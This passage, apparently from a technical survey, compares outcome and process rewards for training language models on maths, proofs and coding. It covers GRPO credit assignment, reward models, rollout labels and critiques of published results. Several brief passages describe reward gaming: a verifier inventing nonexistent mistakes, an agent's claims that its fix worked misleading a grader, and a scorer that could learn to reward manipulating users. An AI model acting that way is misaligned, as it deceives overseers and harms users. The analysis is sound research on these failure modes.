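The answer check gives rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.75. GRPO subtracts the average, which gives the attempts weights of 0.25, −0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 before it divides by the standard deviation. The false second line appears in the first two attempts, so its weights add up to −0.5, while those for the true second line add up to 0.5. The opening line appears in all four, so its weights add up to 0. GRPO therefore makes the false line less likely, although nobody checked any line.

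Sullivan and Koller prove that this update is the same as one from a process reward model that scores each shared stretch of text by the average final reward of the attempts that contain it. The proof covers a version of GRPO that weights all tokens equally and updates once per batch. The equivalence matters in practice only if attempts begin with exactly the same words, which Sullivan and Koller found to be common. The evaluator still receives only the answers, so the differences between the steps' scores come entirely from credit assignment.

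The score's resolution depends on how the developer combines the step labels. Adding them gives the number of correct steps, while multiplying them gives 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is correct 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are correct, but all 100 are correct in only about 37% of attempts.

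Emadi models both factory lines and chains of reasoning, and proves that evidence about an early step fades exponentially with the step's distance from a pass-or-fail result. In one factory example, each stage keeps 85% of the signal, the initial signal strength is 0.2, and the factory tests 10,000 finished items. The usable evidence reaches back about 47 stages, the value of k at which 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.85ᵏ drops to 1. A 50-stage line would need at least one intermediate check.

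Jia and colleagues prove that learning from totals needs at most polynomially more data. Emadi attributes the apparent conflict with this theorem to coverage, which gets exponentially worse with the number of steps in Emadi's setting. The final scores also differ. With ten binary steps, Jia and colleagues' learner would receive a sum with 11 possible values, while Emadi's would receive a pass or a fail.

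### What a bit count leaves out

Bits give a common unit for comparing these schemes. One bit is enough to distinguish two possibilities, two bits four, and three bits eight. With T rewards that can each take k values, the feedback on one attempt can carry at most

T × log₂ k bits.

| Feedback on a ten-step solution | Possible messages | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 |
| One score with eight levels | 8 | 3 |
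| Labels up to the first error | 11 | 3.46 |
| Number of correct steps before the first error | 11 | 3.46 |
| Ten free binary labels | 1,024 | 10 |

Labels are "free" if a step can count as correct even after an earlier mistake. Labels up to the first error have far fewer possible patterns because the first 0 determines all later labels. These figures are all upper limits, reached only when every message is equally likely. If a policy passes 2% of the time, each pass-or-fail score carries about 0.14 bits on average because nearly every score is a fail.

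The number of bits also doesn't measure relevance. An evaluator that tossed a coin for each of the ten steps would produce ten bits per solution, none of them about the solution. In the flight-booking example, one bit from the database shows whether the customer has a reservation, which is more useful than a long list of scores for the agent's politeness.

Timing and resolution can partly substitute for each other because either can increase the number of possible messages, but neither can substitute for evaluator information. An answer check with 1,024 score levels can convey up to ten bits, but among solutions that end in 18, its score still gives no information about whether the working was sound.

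### What published comparisons can show

Even if the properties can vary separately, they tend to be correlated in practice. A program can compare an answer with a key using very little computation, and the natural result is a single yes or no. A person who reads a solution line by line could mark each line with little extra effort. Lightman and colleagues point out that, without an easily checked answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. Labelling up to that mistake therefore takes about as much work as judging the whole solution.

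The usual definitions of outcome and process rewards also combine the three properties. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as 1 when a verifier accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise, and a process reward as the sum of scores for the steps. *Reward-SQL* (2025), on training models to write database queries, defines an outcome reward as a single reward for final success or failure, and a process reward as a score between 0 and 1 for each step. A researcher who switches from one type of reward to the other under either paper's definitions can easily change all three properties at once.

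If "process" beats "outcome" in an experiment, we need to know which properties changed. The eight schemes in the pen example form 28 pairs, of which twelve differ in one property, twelve in two and four in all three. One of those four pairs is a binary answer check at the end and a reader's graded score for every line. If one of these did better than the other, we couldn't tell which of the three changes was responsible.

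In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter language model on grade-school maths with either an outcome reward or a process reward. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The process reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. After training, the model given the outcome reward answered 53.75% of the test questions correctly, and the model given the process reward answered 63.73%.

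The paper attributes the ten-point gap to step-level supervision, but its process reward, like the reward it is compared with, is one number per solution. The timing is therefore the same, and the result isn't evidence for giving a reward at each step. The two rewards differ in evaluator information, since the process reward depends on the working and a reference solution, and in scoring resolution, since the share of matching steps can take many values. The length penalty is another difference. Training a third model with a reward of 1 if every step matched and 0 otherwise would have helped to separate the effect of information from that of resolution.

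Each figure also comes from a single training run, and Palandye and colleagues call the gap indicative rather than statistically confirmed. The effect on reasoning is unclear. According to the abstract, the process reward led to more valid steps and solution lengths closer to the reference, but the results on 45 test questions show the opposite. The process-trained model's reasoning was valid in 22% of its solutions, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model, and its solution lengths were further from the reference.

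A comparison can also change things other than the properties of the feedback. Lightman and colleagues trained their large ORM on 100 random solutions per problem. They trained their large PRM on a set about a tenth the size, which they had deliberately filled with convincing wrong answers. They say that these training sets are not directly comparable, and they ran a smaller experiment in which they trained every reward model on the same solutions.

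### Criterion and horizon

Two evaluators can match on all three properties and still disagree because they apply different criteria. Uesato and colleagues note that a person who scores reasoning steps may judge the steps themselves or defer to how they turned out. For the flawed solution, a reader who judges the steps gives 1, 0, 0, 0, while a reader who defers to the result sees that the answer is right and gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Both read all four lines and give each a binary label.

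The criterion is therefore a fourth property that can vary independently. One also can't tell from the labels alone how much an evaluator saw, because 1, 1, 1, 1 could come from the answer check or from a reader who deferred to the answer. Unlike the other three properties, a criterion has no natural scale from less to more, which may be why people who call feedback "fine-grained" or "dense" often leave it out.

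One criterion can also combine both questions. Uesato and colleagues define major mistakes to include steps that the solver would have to undo, so a true statement that led to a dead end would count as a mistake because of its consequences.

The *horizon* is how far ahead the algorithm counts rewards when it evaluates a choice. Suppose a policy can write one of two lines. The first scores 0.9, but the three lines after it score 0.2 each. The second scores 0.7, and the three lines after it score 0.9 each. If the algorithm counts only the line's own score, the first line wins by 0.9 to 0.7. If it counts all the scores to the end, the second wins by 3.4 to 1.5.

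The evaluator gives the same scores in both cases, so the horizon is a setting of the training objective, not a property of the feedback. Unlike potential-based shaping, changing the horizon can change which policy is best. Uesato and colleagues' PRM-RL uses one-line episodes, which give it the shortest horizon. MONA, a method for training agents, also limits the horizon by design.

The three properties are therefore not enough to predict what a policy will learn, which also depends on the criterion and the horizon.

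### Schemes with two signals

Some developers train a policy on both an outcome reward, which checks the answer, and a process reward, which scores the steps. Palandye and colleagues added the two in fixed proportions. Accuracy was 61.1% with 90% of the weight on the process reward, 57.4% with 50%, and 49.3% with 10%. The last figure is lower than with the outcome reward alone, but the difference may be due to chance because each setting was run only once.

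*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) switches between the signals instead of adding them. The method builds on GRPO and targets ties in which every attempt in a group fails. Before training, the smaller of the paper's two models made no correct attempts on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset.

VeriGate uses the answer check whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. If all the answers are wrong, it switches to a PRM, and if all are right, it uses neither signal. A single label such as "process-based" or "hybrid" would hide most of this, so it is clearer to describe each signal separately:

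| | Answer check | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator information | Final answer and answer key | Problem and steps so far |
| Reward timing | One reward per attempt | One reward per step |
| Scoring resolution | Two values | Effectively continuous |
| Criterion | Is the answer right? | Is the step good? |
| When it applies | Some attempts succeed and some fail | All attempts fail |

The separate descriptions help predict what VeriGate can correct. The PRM scores only groups with no right answers, so it will never score the flawed pen solution during training, because that solution's final answer is right. If another attempt in the group fails, VeriGate reinforces every line of the flawed solution, including "25% of 24 is 8". VeriGate gives the policy something to learn from on problems the policy can't yet solve, but it doesn't correct bad working behind right answers.

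When the PRM is in use, VeriGate credits each step with its return-to-go, which is the sum of that step's score and all later scores. It then subtracts the average return over all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation. If the scores are never negative, using these returns favours early steps. In a three-step attempt where every step scores 0.5, the returns are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so the first step gets more credit than the last even though their scores are equal.

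Agrawal and colleagues tested several variants of the method with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The averages below cover six maths tests.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| PRM only, one combined score per attempt | 10.0% |
| PRM only, step scores | 21.7% |
| Switching, one combined PRM score per attempt | 26.7% |
| Switching, each step credited with its own score | 25.3% |
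| Switching, each step credited with its own and later scores (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Keeping the answer check made the largest difference. When the PRM gave one combined score, switching raised the average from 10.0% to 26.7%. Moving from that combined score to step scores added only about one point, and this changed more than timing, because the combined score multiplies the step scores while VeriGate adds them. The last two rows use the same PRM and switching rule but differ in horizon, and the longer horizon scored 2.5 points higher.

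These differences are small enough to treat with caution. About two-thirds of VeriGate's gain over GRPO comes from one test, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that uses only the answer check, averaged 26.6%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate averaged 43.6% and GRPO 42.0%. Agrawal and colleagues say average accuracy improved by about 20% for the small model and 12% for the large one. But those figures match the average of the percentage gains on each test, which gives a lot of weight to tests where accuracy started low.

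## One score at the end from an evaluator that has read the work

A reader can read all four lines of the flawed pen solution and then give it a single 0. This is outcome feedback in its timing, because the policy gets one score after the episode ends, but process feedback in its evaluator information, because the score depends on the working.

Recent papers on mathematical proofs tend to label rewards by their timing. *QED-Nano* (2026), on training a small model to write proofs, has a language model grade each whole proof and calls the grades "outcome rewards". *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every line of a proof. It calls the reward for the whole proof "outcome-based" and the rewards for individual tactics (the commands in the proof) "process-based". But the same program checks the same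 text in both cases, and one invalid tactic makes the whole proof fail. An answer check, which people also call outcome feedback, would pass the flawed pen solution.

With this mixed case, researchers can change the evaluator's information and the reward timing separately. To change the information, they can replace the evaluator with an answer check that also gives one score at the end. To change the timing, they can have the same evaluator score each step.

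### Three ways to label the same solutions

Lightman and colleagues made both comparisons in a small-scale experiment in 2023. They used models similar in design to GPT-4 but pretrained with about 200 times less compute. A small model wrote between 1 and 200 solutions to each problem, and the researchers labelled the same solutions in three ways. Two of the three used their large PRM, which had learned from human step labels, as a stand-in for a human reader. If it spots the mistakes in the two pen solutions from the last section, the labels look like this:

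| Labelling | Flawed solution (answer 18) | Subtraction slip (answer 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 1 | 0 |
| One verdict from the large PRM, positive only if it accepts every step | 0 | 0 |
| Step labels from the large PRM, up to the first rejected step | 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

They trained small reward models on each kind of label and had each model pick the best of 500 solutions to a problem. The step labels led to significantly more right answers than either kind of single label, whatever the size of the training set. The single verdict did noticeably better than the answer check.

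The reward model trained on the verdict did better than the one trained on the answer check, even though the test counted only final answers. The answer check's labels matched the test exactly, while the verdict marked some solutions wrong that the test would have counted as right. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap to the verdict's better labels for solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. For example, a solution containing the line "25% of 24 is 8" reaches the right total only if a second mistake cancels the first. A reward model that learns to distrust such lines will therefore pick more right answers overall.

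Both of these labellings give one binary label per solution, so neither the number of labels nor the resolution can explain the gap. But the large PRM had no answer key, so it did not simply have more information than the answer check. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves one back, and the solver must find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution gave 1/6 because it overlooked that Bob has two balls of the matching colour to choose from. The large PRM missed this error, which an answer check would have caught. The large PRM also judged whether every step was right, while the answer check covered only the final answer. The experiment therefore shows that reading the steps without a key gave better labels than checking answers with one, but not how much a reader with the key would have added.

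The verdict and the step labels come from the same reading of the same text, with the evaluator's information and the criterion for a good step held fixed. Anyone who has the step labels can work out the verdict, but the verdict leaves out the position of the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues believe this is why step labels did better.

This comparison still changes more than one thing. The step labels contain more information than the single verdict, and they are placed at particular points in the text, whereas training copies the verdict to every token. The models also ranked solutions differently, one by its prediction at the last token and the other by the product of its step scores. A fourth reward model, trained to predict the position of the first mistake as a single number, would have helped to separate the effect of the labels' content from the effect of their placement. Nobody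 trained a policy, so the result applies to labels for reward models and doesn't show that a policy learns better from a reward at each step.

Lightman and colleagues weren't sure which of the two single-label methods was the proper "outcome" baseline. Checking answers is more explicitly outcome-based, but they thought the MATH dataset arguably exaggerates its main weakness, which is that it accepts right answers with wrong working. They considered the verdict more relevant and encouraged readers to draw their own conclusions. The choice affects how large the advantage of process supervision appears, because its advantage over the verdict comes only from the extra labels, while its advantage over the answer check also includes the benefit of reading the steps.

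Their large-scale comparison can't be divided this way because it set human step labels against automatic answer checks, so information and the number of labels changed together. The ORM's training set was also larger, but the small-scale experiment suggests that the PRM's convincing wrong answers made each of its labels about 2.6 times as useful. Training the ORM on the PRM's solutions would have caused another problem, since most of them had wrong answers, and mixing in random solutions did not improve the ORM. On recent AP and AMC exams in science and mathematics, the PRM's picks were right 72.9% of the time and the ORM's 63.8%, but we can't tell how much of that gap comes from reading the work.

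### Learning to read steps from answer labels

An evaluator can learn to read the work without step labels. Uesato and colleagues trained an ORM only on final answers, then compared its predictions on 162 solutions with labels for correct reasoning and labels for correct final answers. Across all the steps, the predictions agreed with the reasoning labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels 77% of the time.

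Some of this would happen with any sensible scorer. In the solution with the subtraction slip, the answer labels are 0, 0, 0, 0 and the reasoning labels are 1, 1, 0, 0. After line 2 nothing has gone wrong yet, and the ORM's input doesn't include the later slip. If the ORM predicts success at that point, it matches the reasoning label rather than the answer label, even though it was trained on answer labels.

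The last line gives a better test because no mistakes can come after it. There the two labels differ only when the answer is right and the working is wrong, as in the flawed pen solution. The ORM's predictions still matched the reasoning labels more closely. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than checking an answer by calculating it internally.

They then measured reasoning errors, the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. Two people rated solutions to 200 problems for each model. The brackets in the table show the range from errors that both raters found to errors that at least one found. "Prompted" models started with five worked examples in the prompt, and "supervised" models started with fine-tuning on human-written solutions. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions and a reward model helped choose one.

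| Start | Feedback in training | Chooser at test time | Reasoning errors | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Answer check | ORM | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Prompted | ORM, one score per solution | ORM | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Supervised | No reinforcement learning | ORM | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
| Supervised | Answer check | ORM | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% |
| Supervised | ORM, one score per solution | ORM | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
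| Supervised | PRM, one score per line | PRM | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

For the prompted models, replacing the answer check with the ORM lowered reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%. Each complete solution still got one score at the end, and no human had labelled any steps. This is the experiment's best evidence that a single score from an evaluator that reads the work can improve reasoning.

The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. If we count only the errors that both raters found, the order reverses, with 2.1% for the model trained on answer checks and 2.6% for the one trained on ORM scores. The raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but most solutions were fine, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the same kind of annotator marked the first mistake in the training data,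 kappa was 0.915. Uesato and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to how subtle the mistakes are in solutions that end in the right answer.

The ORM also kept only one solution per problem, while the answer check kept every solution with a correct answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from finer scores or stricter selection rather than from reading the steps.

For the supervised models, training with whole-solution scores gave a reasoning-error rate of 3.4%, and training with per-line scores gave 3.8%. This is weak evidence that timing doesn't matter, because the experiment had little room to show a difference between any of the methods. The answer check reached 3.7%, and even the model with no reinforcement learning reached 4.4%. Using the ORM to choose solutions at test time had already removed most of the errors. When the model with no reinforcement learning chose by majority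 vote instead, its error rate was 11.4%.

Having each model write a single answer, without voting or a reward model, shows more clearly what the policy itself learned. The supervised model got 41.1% of final answers wrong before reinforcement learning. This fell to 35.0% after training with the answer check, 34.4% with per-line PRM scores and 31.2% with whole-solution ORM scores, so the ORM did better here than the PRM.

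That still doesn't isolate timing, because the two reward models learned from different labels and the two methods searched differently. When Uesato and colleagues chose solutions line by line at test time, they found that the candidates for a line often all contained the same mistake, while complete solutions varied more. The per-line method may have done worse because of this search problem, even if frequent rewards are useful.

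Uesato and colleagues also caution against expecting the same results outside mathematics. A wrong step in a maths problem usually leads to a wrong answer, so a scorer trained on answers learns to give wrong steps low scores. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can help produce a highly rated outcome. For example, manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report. A scorer trained on those reports could learn to reward the manipulation even if it reads the entire conversation.

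### Grading whole proofs

A developer can grade the pens problem by checking the answer or by reading the working. Many proof problems have no final answer to compare with a key, because the statement to prove is already given. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on such problems with a grader that reads each whole proof.

The grader, called a verifier, is a language model that receives the problem, the proof and a set of written criteria, but no reference solution. It writes an analysis of any flaws it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or missing details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or critical gap.

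To train the verifier, DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs and asked mathematicians to score a sample. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's. If the expert gave 0.5 and the verifier gave 1, it earned 0.5. (A separate check required the right format.)

This reward had the same weakness as the answer check. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because of a gap in its third paragraph. A verifier that misses the gap, reports a nonexistent mistake elsewhere and gives 0 earns the full reward. The verifier read the proof, but its training reward depended only on the final score, not on the analysis behind it.

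Shao and colleagues fixed this with a *meta-verifier*, a second model that reads the analysis and judges whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this judgement, so the verifier could no longer earn full marks by inventing mistakes. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as judged by the meta-verifier itself. This made the verifier's reasons more trustworthy, but the scores that the proof-writing model would receive were no more accurate than before.

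The better reasons helped produce more training data. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several independent analyses, and the meta-verifier checked those that reported problems. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof received a 1. The remaining proofs went to human experts or were discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling, and DeepSeek reports that the resulting labels agreed well with expert judgement.

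The proof-writing model also had to assess its own work. Its reward, leaving aside the format check, was

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × a × q

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, a is 1 minus the distance between the model's own score and the verifier's, and q is the quality of the model's self-analysis. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5. If the model says so and gives good reasons, it earns 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If it claims a perfect proof, it earns at most 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50. The policy still gets one reward per response, but the reward can take more than the verifier's three values.

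With this training and a lot of computation at test time, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs. For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, wrote 64 analyses of each and refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The model's learned verification skills therefore contributed to the results at test time as well as during training.

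These results show that a model trained with one score per proof can reach a very high level. They don't show whether step scores would have helped, since Shao and colleagues did not train a comparable model with them. They also don't measure the benefit of reading the proof, because there was no answer check to compare it with.

Later work has used smaller graders. *QED-Nano* started with a small model trained on DeepSeekMath-V2's outputs, then trained it further with grades from a 20-billion-parameter judge, chosen partly for its speed. Each response got a single grade, even though it could be 50,000 tokens long. The training set excluded problems that the starting model never solved or solved at least 70% of the time. With so few rewards, it makes sense to use problems where attempts are likely to get different grades.

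Formal proofs would allow a cleaner test of timing. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* labels every tactic from the first error onwards as wrong and combines these labels with the whole-proof reward. A researcher could instead train one policy on the labels and another on the whole-proof reward. The checker, the proofs and the definition of an error would be the same, so any difference would come from where the rewards are placed and how much information they give about the position of the first error.

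### Tests and transcript readers for software agents

Developers can check a software agent's work by running its code against tests or by having a model read it. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) calls these "execution-based" and "execution-free" verification. Running tests shows how the code behaves but can require a separate set-up for each task. Reading takes fewer resources, but the model may respond to style instead of checking whether the code works.

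*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared a verifier that ran tests with one that read the transcript, as ways to choose among finished attempts. An agent made 26 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub. At least one attempt succeeded for 64.4% of the tasks. The verifier that ran tests picked a successful attempt for 43.7% of the tasks, the one that read the transcript for 42.8%, and a combination of the two for 51.0%.

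As in the flight-booking example, each verifier had information the other lacked. The transcript reader couldn't run the code, and the tests didn't measure how the agent had worked. The tests also produced many ties. For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the best-ranked correct changes from the best-ranked incorrect ones. The combined method used the reader to shortlist attempts, ranked these by the number of tests they passed and broke ties with the reader's score. Part of its advantage therefore came from finer scores, but those scores had to contain relevant information, because breaking ties at random would not have helped on average.

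Jain and colleagues also varied what the transcript reader received. A *patch* is the set of code changes that the agent submits.

| Reader's input | Tasks where it picked a successful attempt |
|---|---|
| Patch only | 37.6% |
| Transcript without the agent's thoughts | 41.4% |
| Patch and full transcript, including thoughts | 42.8% |

This comparison isolates the effect of evaluator information fairly well, because each verifier learned from successful and unsuccessful attempts and gave one continuous score at the end. Reading how the agent worked helped the verifier judge the result, even though success depended only on whether the final code passed the tests.

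The agent's thoughts can also mislead the reader. In one failed attempt, the reader paid most attention to passages where the agent declared that its fix worked, and it judged the attempt successful. Jain and colleagues conclude that readers rely heavily on such thoughts, but their own figures suggest a smaller role. Removing the thoughts from the full transcript lowered the result by 1.4 points, while keeping only the patch lowered it by 5.2. Most of the benefit of the full transcript seems to have come from the agent's actions and the tool results.

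*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) used a transcript reader to train an agent. Like the ORM of Uesato and colleagues, the reader learned only from outcomes, here whether the code passed tests, but it read the whole transcript when it scored. The agent solved 51.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks when test results were the only reward, and 54.8% when the reader's score was added to the test result. On four other sets of programming tasks, the average was 25.5% with tests alone, 25.9% with the reader alone and 27.7% with both.

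Every agent got one reward per attempt, so these results aren't evidence for or against rewarding individual steps. Shum and colleagues attribute much of the gain to finer scores, because a pass-or-fail test gives any two failed attempts the same score. But the evaluator also added information from the transcript, and the combined reward subtracted half a point for unfinished attempts.

Their work also raises a doubt about reward models tested only on choosing among finished attempts, as in the small-scale experiment of Lightman and colleagues. Two early readers from their own work were almost equally good at this, improving the agent's success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. But they behaved very differently as rewards, and training with the second reader collapsed. The second reader often gave failures high scores and successes low ones. Picking the best attempt requires only that a good one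 score highest, whereas reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the attempts.

A researcher could separate information from resolution by training another agent with the same tests and reader, but randomly rounding the reader's score to 0 or 1 in a way that keeps its average the same. If this agent still did better than one trained with tests alone, the gain could not depend on the reader's continuous scale.

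## Step scores computed from later outcomes

A developer can score every step of a solution without anyone reading the steps. To score line 2 of the flawed pen solution, a program could have a model finish the problem from that line several times and count how often it reaches 18. People usually call such scores process feedback, because every step gets one. But the program only checks final answers, so although the scores have the timing of process feedback, they contain only outcome information.

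### Rollout estimates

A *rollout* is a sampled continuation from some point in an attempt, and a *rollout estimate* is the share of rollouts that succeed. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used rollouts to label mathematical solutions without human annotators. It defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer" and estimates it like this:

1. Cut a finished solution into steps.
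2. Give a model, called the *completer*, the problem and the solution up to and including step t.
3. Sample N continuations, each running to a final answer. Wang and colleagues used eight.
4. Compare the answers with the key and count the right ones, K.
5. Turn the count into a label. The *soft label* is K/N. The *hard label* is 1 if at least one continuation was right and 0 if none was.

The labels then train a PRM, which can score new solutions without any rollouts.

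Suppose five of eight continuations from "25% of 24 is 8" still end in 18. Some of them might notice the slip and redo the discount, while others might make a second mistake that cancels the first. The soft label for line 2 is 5/8 = 0.625, and the hard label is "correct". With invented counts for the other lines, the whole solution looks like this:

| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
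| Continuations that end in 18 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Soft label | 1 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Hard label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reader's label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four hard labels are all 1, just as they would be if the result of an answer check were copied to every line. The soft labels drop at the first mistake but rise again as the solution gets closer to 18, and the last line gets the maximum score because it states the right answer.

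Both kinds of label are still in use. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes them as the two common strategies.

### The chance of success is not correctness

A rollout estimate approximates

q = P(final answer is right | problem, steps so far, completer)

and the completer belongs in that formula as much as the steps do. A different completer gives a different q for the same line. The reader's question, whether the line is true, has an answer that doesn't depend on who finishes the problem.

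A step's score can differ from its correctness. A weak completer may fail from a sound step because the rest of the problem is too hard for it, while a strong completer may succeed from a false step by correcting the error. A completer that always recovered would give every unfinished solution eight out of eight, so its labels would contain no information about where the mistakes were.

Chance also affects the labels. With eight continuations, a step whose true chance of success is 0.5 produces five or more successes about 36% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) argues against training a PRM to reproduce the observed ratio as if it were the true chance, since a second batch of continuations could give a different ratio. It proposes treating the label as a count, K successes out of N, so that training can account for how small N is.

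More continuations make the soft label more precise. They do something odder to the hard label, which is 1 with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If the completer recovers from a false step 10% of the time, the step gets the label "correct" 34% of the time with four continuations, 57% with eight, and almost always with 64. A sound step on a hard problem might also have a q of 0.1, and the formula gives it the same probabilities, but there the extra continuations help because "correct" is the right label.

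Wang and colleagues saw a version of this when they labelled 160 steps of grade-school maths solutions by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. Sampling more continuations made the hard labels less accurate, which the team attributed to false positives, but it moved the soft labels steadily closer to the human ones. PRMs trained on hard and soft labels still performed about equally well, and the team used hard labels for convenience.

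They also used the PRM to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm. Some policies got the PRM's reward at the end of each step, and others got an ORM's reward at the end of the response. The numbers below are the share of problems that each policy solved in one attempt.

| Policy | Test | Before | ORM, one reward | PRM, step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
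| LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B | MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

Nobody read the steps to produce either set of labels, so human judgement of the steps can't explain the gains of 0.8 to 2.4 points. The timing of the feedback might explain them, but the PRM's labels also contained more information about outcomes, because they used eight extra continuations at every step while the ORM's labels used a single check of each answer.

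The PRM's scores estimate expected success, not the change in it, so using them directly as rewards also carries the risk that Jia and colleagues identified.

### Rollouts, model judges and people

If rollouts measure something other than correctness, a PRM trained on them should be worse at finding mistakes than one trained on readers' judgments. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team tested this in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), after their own attempt to build a PRM from rollouts gave disappointing results.

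They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on different labels and tested each in two ways. In the first test, the PRM picked the solution it rated best out of eight for each problem, and only that solution's final answer was checked. The second test was ProcessBench, in which a model has to find the first wrong step of a solution or report that there isn't one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with a mistake and its accuracy on solutions without one, so a model that calls every solution correct scores zero.

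| Source of labels | Solutions | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 | F1 on GSM8K (easy) | F1 on OlympiadBench (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 62.5 | 13.7 |
| Rollouts (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.4 |
| Model judge (same new data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 39.4 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 50.7 |

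Only the two middle rows use the same solutions. In the third row, a 72-billion-parameter language model read and judged each step. The human labels come from different problems and a different model's solutions, so the gap between the last two rows could have several causes.

In the middle rows, the PRM trained on rollouts beat the one trained on the judge's labels by 13 points on easy problems and lost to it by 20 on hard ones. This fits the account above. From a sound step in an easy problem, a completer nearly always reaches the right answer, so a failure usually indicates a mistake. On an olympiad problem, it may fail even from a sound step. The breakdown of the OlympiadBench score supports this reading. The PRM trained on rollouts accepted only 41.3% of the flawless solutions, compared with 97.1% for the one trained on the judge's labels, and was also worse at locating real mistakes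 (12.7% compared with 24.7%).

In the best-of-8 column, the new rollout labels are slightly ahead. Zhang and colleagues explain this reversal by noting that the test counts a solution like the flawed one about the pens as a success, so a PRM that spots the false line and marks the solution down gets no credit for it. The gaps in that column are also small, and a majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than all four.

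They then looked only at ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step. The largest group, 259 solutions, comes from Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad-level problems. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the mistake in 1.2% of these 259 solutions, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%.

### Do these scorers drift towards the answer?

Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that many PRMs have shifted from scoring the process to scoring the outcome. As evidence, they report that four published PRMs gave the lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. When a developer ranks solutions by their lowest step score or by the product of the scores, a low score on the final step largely determines the ranking. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shift to developers' habit of tuning PRMs on best-of-N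 tests.

The evidence doesn't show that rollouts are the cause. Two of the four PRMs, both called EurusPRM, learn token scores from outcome labels without using rollouts. Even in a PRM that does learn from rollouts, a low last score isn't necessarily a sign of drift. Once a solution has stated a wrong answer, its chance of ending in the right one is zero, so a perfect estimator of success would give that step its lowest score.

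This also affects how to combine the scores. Suppose the estimated chances of success after four steps are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Their product is only 0.24, even though the solution reached the right answer. Multiplying makes sense if each number is the probability that one step is correct, but here each number already reflects the earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked much better for several PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product and the minimum worked better for those trained on human or model judgements. However, using only the last score makes a PRM very similar to an ORM.

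### Filtering and correcting the labels

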